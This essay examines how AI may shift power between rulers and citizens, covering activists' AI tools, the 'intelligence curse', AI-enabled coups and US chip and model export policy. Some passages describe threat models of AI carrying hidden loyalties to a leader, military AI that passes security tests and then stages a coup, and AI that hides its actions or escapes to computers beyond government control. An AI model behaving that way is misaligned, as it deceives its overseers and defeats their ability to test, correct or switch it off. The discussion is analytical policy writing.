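More autonomous AI would weaken these limits further, but unevenly. Gunitsky thinks AI systems will need engineers for the foreseeable future, although a prominent AI researcher told him that the systems would soon run themselves. Much of the engineers' work is writing and repairing software, which AI agents increasingly do, so the group a ruler depends on will probably shrink. An essay for the legal site Lawfare argues that AI law enforcement already tends to concentrate power among fewer people. A smaller group is easier for a ruler to pay and watch, but each member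 can do more damage by turning against him.

A ruler would still have to trust whoever decides what the AI obeys. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. A ruler with such a workforce would no longer need to choose between loyalty and competence. But the paper also warns that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Such an AI would be worse for him than a disloyal minister, because one person could give the same hidden loyalty to thousands of copies at once.

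Physical force will be harder to automate than paperwork. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) argued that a leader would have a strong incentive to develop technology that automates oppression, because it would remove the need for a large human police force. Drones can already follow a crowd, and armed ones can kill people in it. But it still takes people to search a flat, guard a prison or arrest someone without killing her, and a government that had only lethal machines would struggle to use limited force.

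## How AI changes what citizens can do and how much rulers need them

Governments have depended on ordinary people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. AI could take over much of this, so a ruler who automates his government may need most people much less, though he will still need engineers and police for some time. AI also lets ordinary people do things that used to require money or specialists, such as translating testimony, searching thousands of records or writing secure software, and activists already use it for this. Citizens' loss of bargaining power is mostly a prediction, and much of the evidence for it comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

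### What activists have done with AI

Alex Gladstein works for the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American organisation that supports dissidents. In HRF's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), he recalls that only two years earlier AI had looked good for dictators and bad for their opponents. HRF began to see it differently in January 2026 because of OpenClaw, a free program that lets people message an AI model of their choice to give it tasks. Gladstein says dissidents can now build complicated software in hours instead of weeks, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000.

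HRF set up an "Agent Camp" to teach activists to use such tools. Since May, the activists have been able to choose between a leading commercial model, whose provider can read everything they type, and a model that runs in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a cloud computer that the computer's operator cannot see inside. HRF has also paired eight dissidents with software developers, who built working tools in 28 hours, according to its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6*.

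These software demonstrations show that activists can get tools built quickly and cheaply, but Gladstein describes no case in which a tool exposed an official, protected a source or brought more people to a protest.

Activists in Belarus and Venezuela have used AI in political conflicts. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), a report on a Harvard workshop for organisers, technologists and scholars, mentions both cases. In Belarus, opponents of Alexander Lukashenko put forward a chatbot as a candidate to protest against the limits on real opposition. In Venezuela, AI newsreaders reported on repression during Nicolás Maduro's crackdown in 2024. Russian state television uses artificial presenters to save on salaries, but in Venezuela they kept journalists' faces off the screen. This benefited the journalists whether or not the broadcasts changed anyone's mind, although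 the police could still look for the people who made them.

Some organisers at the workshop had used chatbots to contact supporters, and were surprised that many responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. Nobody yet knows whether those supporters later did more for the cause. The workshop's hosts planned to test the most promising tools in late 2026. They also worry that activists who leave routine work to AI will never learn to organise, or will neglect the personal relationships that hold a movement together.

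Some tools that people credit to AI hardly depend on it. Albert Cevallos, writing in the Journal of Democracy in 2025, gives the examples of the messaging app Signal and an Amnesty International toolkit that detects spyware. But Signal's encryption works without AI, and the toolkit mainly searches a phone for known traces of an attack.

AI's effect on what citizens can do has been measured best in fact-checking. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people looked into political questions. Those who used AI became better at telling true statements from false ones, but only by about as much as people do with an ordinary internet search. Page also describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find and publish suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Rosie does work that would take volunteers a very long time, but it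 works only if the government publishes the claims. In China, officials declare their assets to the party, which keeps the declarations secret.

### Whether governments gain more

Gladstein's best argument is that AI would make a bigger difference to dissidents than to governments, because governments already have investigators, designers and publicists, while most dissident groups have none. This is probably right about office work. But even the Stasi never had enough people to watch everybody, and AI does that work too. Governments also have more to spend. The Human Rights Foundation reports that Russia is putting $29 million into AI censorship.

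Governments can also arrest the organisers they identify, whereas an organiser who identifies a secret policeman can only publish his name.

Gladstein imagines a pro-democracy group in Turkey whose AI reads staff meeting transcripts, weekly reports and internal messages to draft a report to donors in minutes. This would save a small group a lot of time, but it would also put everything the police might want to know in one place. A trusted execution environment stops the cloud company from reading the data, but it doesn't help if officers seize an unlocked phone or force someone to give up a password.

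Activists have the worst access to AI where they most need its help. Chenoweth and colleagues note that a government can shut down the internet, and that many groups cannot afford the best models. In China, regulators can block foreign chatbots, and Liu and colleagues found that Chinese chatbots usually refused to help with peaceful political activity there. Gladstein therefore wants open-weight models to become the standard. He says the newest ones are all an activist needs, and that by May a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone.

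He may well be right about translating and drafting. AI probably helps activists most when they are in exile or in countries where independent groups can still work openly and publish what they find. It can do less for someone in Xinjiang, where using a phone in an unusual way could attract the police.

### Why rulers have needed people

Many of the ways citizens can put pressure on a government work only if the government needs its citizens. A strike deprives it of output, and a tax revolt deprives it of money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and large companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their power. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the first reason and weaken the second.

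*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about states. It follows the historian Charles Tilly, who thought rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. Even a dictator needs guards and officials, who may refuse his orders.

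Drago and Laine compare AI to the metals used in ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Drago and Laine fear AI will be more like bronze, because a few companies and states will control it.

Their conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

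- rulers have given people rights and services partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers
- AI and robots will be able to do most of that work better or more cheaply
- governments will be able to live on the income from AI
- rulers who no longer need people will stop investing in them and listening to them
- people will be unable to prevent this by voting, going to court or rebelling

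AI could remove a government's economic reason to educate its citizens. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on educating a girl, which raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000, and collects 30 per cent of the increase in tax. It gets $15,000 back. If AI can do most of what she learned, her education might raise her earnings by only $10,000, and the government would get back $3,000. It would then pay for her schooling only if it expected at least $7,000 worth of other benefits, such as votes, loyalty or a lower risk of unrest. These political benefits may still be large enough to justify the spending.

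The political reasons seem to have mattered a great deal. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when they faced a greater threat of revolution. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance while banning the socialist party he was competing with. If rulers gave way mainly out of fear, AI's effect on policing matters more than its effect on jobs, and a government with better surveillance has less to fear.

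China also shows that a government may need its workers and still give them few political rights. The party depended on the work of hundreds of millions of people. It gave them schools, roads and rising incomes, but no right to organise or to choose their government. If the party stopped needing their work, they could lose much of these benefits, and they would have few political rights to lose.

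### What oil money did for dictators

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty. Political scientists also use the term for the claim that oil helps dictators survive. A ruler who sells oil can keep taxes low and pay his supporters, so fewer people have a reason to demand a say in government, and he has less need to bargain with them.

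In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this claim. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with its own past and found that oil did not make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross analysed the same data and agreed with them about the years before the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per head, in 2007 dollars, became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries democratised at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when the threshold was $500 per head.

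Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, just as prices rose sharply. Lall (2017), using statistical methods to allow for missing data, also found that oil held back democracy only after the nationalisations.

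The question is still open. Some political scientists argue that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa produced what looks like a worldwide effect. Comparing each country with its own past would not remove the effects of events that hit one region after 1980. On balance the evidence favours Andersen and Ross, though with less certainty than Drago and Laine suggest.

If Andersen and Ross are right, AI will free rulers from depending on taxpayers only where the government gets the profits. At present those profits go mainly to companies, the leading ones American or Chinese. A dictator who rents AI from abroad is more like the ruler of an oil state in 1950, when foreigners kept most of the oil money. He could still save on officials and soldiers, but he would have to find the money to pay for the AI.

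Oil also did less harm where rulers already faced limits. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it put the money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Masi and colleagues (2024) later found that income from resources such as oil weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions constrained the executive. Guyana began producing oil recently, and *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that oil has not transformed politics there in the way the resource curse predicts. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect AI to keep dictators in power than to turn established democracies into dictatorships.

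Some oil-rich dictators do provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which persuaded some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with advanced AI could detect nearly every threat and would have less reason to be generous. Even Oman's sultan, who provided hospitals and schools, kept political power for himself.

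### Jobs, taxes and customers

AI has not replaced human labour in general. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes that as a plausible future, but says manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. This matters for political power because governments need guards, soldiers and builders as well as office workers. If AI replaced most accountants and programmers, governments would lose the tax revenue from their wages but would still need people to serve in the army.

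Figures on jobs and wages can show whether AI is starting to make workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy has stayed at about 60 per cent for more than a century, so a large and lasting fall would support their argument. Steady employment now would not refute it, because it concerns systems much more capable than today's.

Employment figures also don't show whether governments can fund themselves from AI income. Drago and Laine suggest watching where tax revenue comes from. In 2022 taxes on companies brought in 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. Drago and Laine say that when other countries' revenue starts to look like this, the curse is taking hold. But Norway, one of their examples, is a democracy,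 so a change in revenue sources would not by itself show that citizens had lost influence.

Governments may not have more money even if AI raises output. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models what happens in the European Union when automation moves income from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. In the main scenario, output rises by 12 per cent, yet further automation of public services increases the strain on public finances in all but two member states. If foreigners own the new machines, the strain rises even when governments provide no extra services. The model assumes that tax rules stay the same, but a determined government could change them. China's treatment of Jack Ma suggests that its government could easily take more from its own AI companies, while a small country that relies on a foreign supplier would find this much harder.

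Businesses would also need somebody to buy what the machines produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so companies that automated everyone's job would lose many of their customers. Drago and Laine answer that states, companies and very rich people could buy from one another and spend their money on data centres, weapons or going to Mars. Nothing in economics rules this out. But many businesses that sell to ordinary people would lose money during the transition, so they would have good reason to support payments to the unemployed.

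Such payments would keep people fed but would not restore their bargaining power. People who lived on a government allowance would depend on the state for nearly everything, as workers in China's old state factories did. An authoritarian government could stop paying anyone who protested.

These figures can't show what rulers will do once they no longer need people, because no government has been in that position. Oil states come closest, but even they need people to run their armies and offices.

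### Angry citizens and machines without fear

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch expects AI to make authoritarian governments less secure. He argues that such governments control people by punishing them and by appealing to their loyalty, and that neither works on software. An AI agent that breaks the law cannot go to prison, and it can copy itself or move to a computer in another country. AI would also leave more people out of work and angry at a government that had promised them growth.

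Veitch is right that a ruler cannot frighten software, but the ruler can have it retrained, restricted or switched off. He can also test it many times before relying on it, which he can't do with a general. This control fails if the AI hides what it is doing or escapes to computers that the government does not run. Democracies would face the same danger, but a ruler who has closed the newspapers and silenced the courts may take longer to discover that something has gone wrong. Veitch supports his argument with reasoning rather than data, and it is strongest for very autonomous systems.

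His point about unemployment has more evidence behind it. When China's exports slowed, strikes increased, but local governments responded with more policing and more social spending, and the party was never in serious danger. AI could cause far more job losses. But people who have lost their jobs to a machine can no longer strike, so they would have to protest in the streets, where surveillance helps the government most. The most dangerous time for a ruler would probably come early, when many people had lost their jobs but AI was not yet bringing in enough money to support them or working well enough to police them.

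People might also act before they lose their leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for neglecting conflict, mobilisation and resistance. Workers who expect AI to replace them can still strike, and in a democracy they can vote for limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues think this will be difficult, because companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also expect competition between states to push governments towards automation even where voters dislike it.

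### Coups that need few people

A small group could use AI to seize power long before AI had replaced most workers. Coup plotters normally need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but their troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought argues that AI could remove this obstacle in established democracies as well as in dictatorships. A head of state could insist that military AI systems put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company could have its systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones. Military robots might pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. A few officials or executives might also have sole access to AI that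 was better than any human expert at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a group outside the state might build its own automated army.

After such a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because the new rulers could replace the people who refused to work. They could eventually replace their own supporters too.

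All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to take power and, in the military cases, armed forces willing to let machines use weapons without a human decision. Forethought expects armies to be cautious at first, but thinks competition with other countries could make them hurry. The plotters might need machines to replace only some thousands of soldiers and officials in the right places, a change that would not show up in employment figures beforehand.

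Forethought recommends clear rules on how governments and AI companies may use advanced AI, and audits for secret loyalties. It also wants several parties to have access to the best systems, and governments to buy critical ones from more than one independent supplier. Democracies have reasons to do all of this, but a dictator, though he would want the audits too, would be unlikely to want rules that stopped him from building an army that obeyed only him.

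## What the China case can and cannot prove in disputes over AI exports

Arguments about selling AI to authoritarian countries often start from China, because many Americans now see China as proof that trading with a dictatorship makes it stronger but no freer. But people draw several conclusions from China's failure to liberalise, and some of them have little to do with AI.

### The verdict that engagement failed

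In December 2017 Donald Trump's first administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that the United States had supported China's rise for decades in the belief that this would liberalise the country, and that it had not. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served under Barack Obama, agreed two months later in Foreign Affairs. "Diplomatic and commercial engagement have not brought political and economic openness," they wrote, in a passage Johnston quotes. According to ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?*, a discussion of their essay, they thought governments of both parties had overestimated their power to change China. Both men later took senior posts under Joe Biden, so this view outlasted Trump's first term.

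Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney, told a House committee in the same month that China was "now quite clearly a revisionist power", one that wants to change the international order. In his 2022 book *Getting China Wrong*, he argued that Western governments had underestimated how determined the party was to keep power and how good it was at doing so, a view that the party's record since 1989 supports.

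In its December 2025 strategy, Trump's second administration also judged that opening trade with China had failed, but on different grounds. It said that opening American markets had made China rich without bringing it into the "rules-based international order". It did not object to one-party rule, and it said it had no wish to impose democracy on other countries.

People who call engagement a failure may mean either that China did not liberalise or that it did not become a cooperative power. Johnston accepts the first charge on political and civil rights but disputes the second. He takes six aims Clinton set out in October 1997, from open trade and arms control to human rights, and argues that China had moved towards five of them by 2019. He admits that the list left out China's militarised claims in the South China Sea.

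### What a China refused normal trade might have become

Johnston mainly objects that critics rarely say what they are comparing engagement with. They seem to assume that without it, the United States would have started containing China twenty years earlier and would now be safer. He describes another possible China, nuclear-armed and ruled by the same party, but shut out of world markets and mobilised against the United States. That China might have undermined governments friendly to Washington, put more pressure on Taiwan and helped North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. Both countries would also have lost the gains from trade.

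Johnston has no more evidence for this history than his opponents have for theirs, and he claims only that it is at least as plausible. This history also mostly concerns foreign policy. Johnston asks whether an isolated China would have been more or less liberal but does not answer.

The United States banned nearly all trade with China from 1950 to 1971, and isolation clearly did not liberalise the country. Those years included the Great Leap Forward and the worst of the Cultural Revolution, though Mao's beliefs explain these disasters far better than the embargo does. Cuba has been under an American embargo since the early 1960s and still has one-party rule.

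The United States could not have isolated China alone in 2000, because European and Japanese companies would have kept trading with it. Containing China would have cost much more than containing the Soviet Union. One contributor to the ChinaFile discussion notes that American trade with the Soviet Union peaked at about $4 billion a year, while trade with China exceeded $600 billion in 2017. The realistic alternatives were to keep reviewing China's trade status every year or to persuade allies to set joint conditions, though Clinton had complained in 1994 that no other country would join him. Either policy would probably have left China somewhat poorer and less trusting of the United States, but we can't know whether it would have made China freer.

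### What one case can show

One counterexample refutes a claim that something always happens. Clinton said in 1997 that growing liberty in China was inevitable, and nearly thirty years later his prediction could still be right only if it has no deadline.

But one case says much less about the weaker claim that trade makes liberalisation more likely. Suppose that a dictatorship has a 10 per cent chance of liberalising within 25 years if trade makes no difference, and a 30 per cent chance if trade helps. (These figures are invented.) Trade would then triple the chance, but seven in ten dictatorships that traded would still not liberalise. Someone who at first thought the two theories equally likely, and then saw one trading dictatorship fail to liberalise, should still give the theory that trade helps a 44 per cent chance of being right:

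0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44

If the theory had instead given liberalisation a 95 per cent chance, the same failure would reduce the theory's chance of being right to about 5 per cent. China's record is therefore strong evidence against confident forecasts but only weak evidence against modest ones. It does not contradict Tabellini and Magistretti's finding that trade with democracies made countries more democratic on average.

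The China case also does not show that contact had no effect. Another ChinaFile contributor points out that American and Chinese organisations worked together from the mid-1990s on changes to Chinese law and policy, for example on the environment. Some effects may have reduced freedom, since growth helped pay for more police.

The details of the China case are more useful for thinking about AI than its outcome. The Communist Party kept control of land, bank loans, courts and internet platforms, and used it to stop economic change from leading to political change. For any AI export, people can ask whether the buyer would have similar means of control.

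### Advanced chips for China

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI. The US government began restricting their sale to China in 2022. But after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

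Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made a case based on market share in April 2026, when he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued in July 2025 for creating dependence, saying that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

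Opponents argue mainly about power. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" while claiming to want to win the AI race. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's position, which begins "Don't send chips to China".

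Neither Huang nor Lutnick claimed that the chips would make China freer, so the failure of Clinton's prediction does not refute their arguments. The history of engagement is more relevant to Lutnick's argument, because the party has usually limited its dependence on foreign technology, as it did when it blocked Google and let Chinese companies take over the market.

Beijing did much the same with Nvidia's H200. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing began approving imports case by case in August. Each buyer had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November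 about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than rely on better American ones.

Supporters of the sales can reply that Beijing learned from American restrictions not to rely on Nvidia. The restrictions probably did strengthen that view, but the Chinese government had set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before they began.

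Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this kind to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. American policy still allows H200 sales case by case. On 19 November a rule took effect that covers Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule should stop companies from evading the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 H200s, a small fraction of what developers use to train a leading model.

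Congress may go further. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require location tracking or stock checks for chips sent abroad, and the third would restrict exports of chip-making machines.

Smuggling weakens all of these controls. In May 2025 Nvidia mocked some of Anthropic's stories about chip smuggling as "tall tales". But on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

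### American-built data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have plenty of money and energy, both useful for running AI. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate part of it. Saudi Arabia has similar plans through Humain, a company its sovereign wealth fund owns. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

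David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the Gulf deals by arguing that these governments would otherwise turn to China. The Emirates also promised to finance equally large data centres in the United States and to align its security rules with American ones. Neither promise concerned political freedom. In its 2025 strategy, the administration promised to stop "hectoring" the Gulf monarchies about their form of government.

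OpenAI came closer to the language used in 2000 to promote trade with China. It presented its overseas data centre programme, which began with Abu Dhabi, as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The United Arab Emirates bans political parties and imprisons critics, and running American software there does not give anyone a vote or a free press.

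Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed large data centres for training AI in the Gulf. In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired published, he wrote that AI's supply chain was "dangerous to hand to authoritarian governments" because they could use it for military dominance or for leverage over democracies. In the same message he explained why Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf anyway, although it would probably enrich dictators. He distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it computing power. That distinction is reasonable, but an investor can also gain influence over a company.

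Clinton's argument about workers leaving state employers hardly applies to these projects, because a data centre needs few workers once it is running. Much of the profit will go to companies that the rulers control, as oil money already does. The data centres will therefore give citizens little new bargaining power, though they may not reduce it much either, because citizens had little to begin with.

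Washington still decides how many chips the Gulf states get. The November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for a group of countries that has long included the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The limit on serving Chinese companies applies there too, so the strictest American conditions concern China rather than the Gulf states' politics.

### The order that switched off two models

Access to an AI model over the internet is much easier to withdraw than China's trade status was. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop every foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched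 off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order. Reuters saw the letter from Lutnick, and Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that he feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method was narrow, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear and transparent law for doing so.

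The order also broadened what counted as an export. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none. One customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

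The episode is good evidence that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours. It also shows that the method can be clumsy, since Americans and allies lost access too. Lutnick was not trying to change how a government treats its citizens, so the episode is no evidence that cutting off AI can do that.

### How far the comparison with China holds

| | Trade with China after 2001 | Chips sold to China | Data centres in the Gulf | Models used over the internet |
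|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Goods, investment and know-how | Computing power | Computing power on its own territory | A model's answers, but not the model |
| Who controls it afterwards | Chinese companies, under the party | The buyer | The operator, under local law | The company that runs the model |
| Whether the supplier can withdraw it | Only future trade, at a high cost | Only future chips and support | Partly, by stopping chips, staff or software | Yes, within hours |
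| How the recipient can limit political effects | Keep control of loans, land and courts | Decide what models built on the chips may say | Restrict who uses the service and for what | Block the model or provide its own |

A chip carries no foreign news or ideas, so selling one to a Chinese company does not repeat Clinton's bet that the internet would liberalise China. Letting Chinese people use an American chatbot would be much closer to that bet, but the Chinese government blocks the leading ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. The hope that China's own models will expose their users to liberal ideas does not depend on American chips.

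The ability to withdraw access gives a government leverage only if it is willing to withdraw it. Chip companies now have the same interest in continued sales as the exporters who lobbied Clinton in 1994. Senator Jim Banks said in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill to limit chip exports. Foreign governments can also prepare for a cut-off. After June 2026, any government that relied on a hosted American model had a good reason to keep an open-weight one in reserve.

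A Gulf ruler could seize a data centre, as governments in the region took over foreign oil companies in the 1970s. But an oil field stays valuable for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the ruler would soon need new ones from the same supplier. This gives Washington more influence than it had over factories in China, at least until another country can supply comparable chips.

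China's experience gives good reason to doubt that selling AI to a country will free its citizens, but it does not show that refusing to sell will. Chinese police bought much of their facial recognition before the chip controls existed, and similar systems do not need the newest chips. The controls could still slow work that needs far more computing power, such as training the largest models. The arguments for the controls depend mostly on military and cyber risks.

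### Amodei on AI and autocracy

Amodei sees no reason to expect that AI by itself will lead to more democracy. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that democracies form a coalition, keep ahead by denying their rivals chips and chip-making equipment, and share the benefits of AI with countries that support them. He hoped that rivals would eventually find it better to join than to compete. This resembles Clinton's conditional trade policy of 1993, except that Amodei wants many countries to set the terms together.

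Amodei also kept part of the old hope about the internet. He suggested that democracies could use AI to open channels of information that autocracies could not block, and that this might gradually make the world more democratic. The Beijing students who ignored foreign news give reason to doubt this, though better access might matter more in a crisis.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he put more weight on the danger. Like Forethought, he argued that AI could free autocrats from the risk that people will refuse their orders. He compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings. The comparison goes too far, because chips have many peaceful uses and China already makes some of its own, but his main point does not depend on it. If AI could make a dictatorship permanent, selling China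 the means and waiting for reform would be a much worse bet than trade was in 2000, because the mistake might be impossible to correct.

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, who favour cooperation with China, argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that neither country can win an AI arms race. They say American restrictions push China to build its own industry and make both governments more suspicious, when the two should be working together on safety. China's behaviour over the H200 partly supports them, because Beijing did turn to its own suppliers, but it kept doing so after Washington relaxed the restrictions, which counts against their argument.

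Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and Huang's wants to sell to them, so both men have a commercial interest in the policy they recommend. Their disagreement is mostly about chips, and governments can continue other kinds of exchange without selling them. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though they did not agree about chip exports or democracy.
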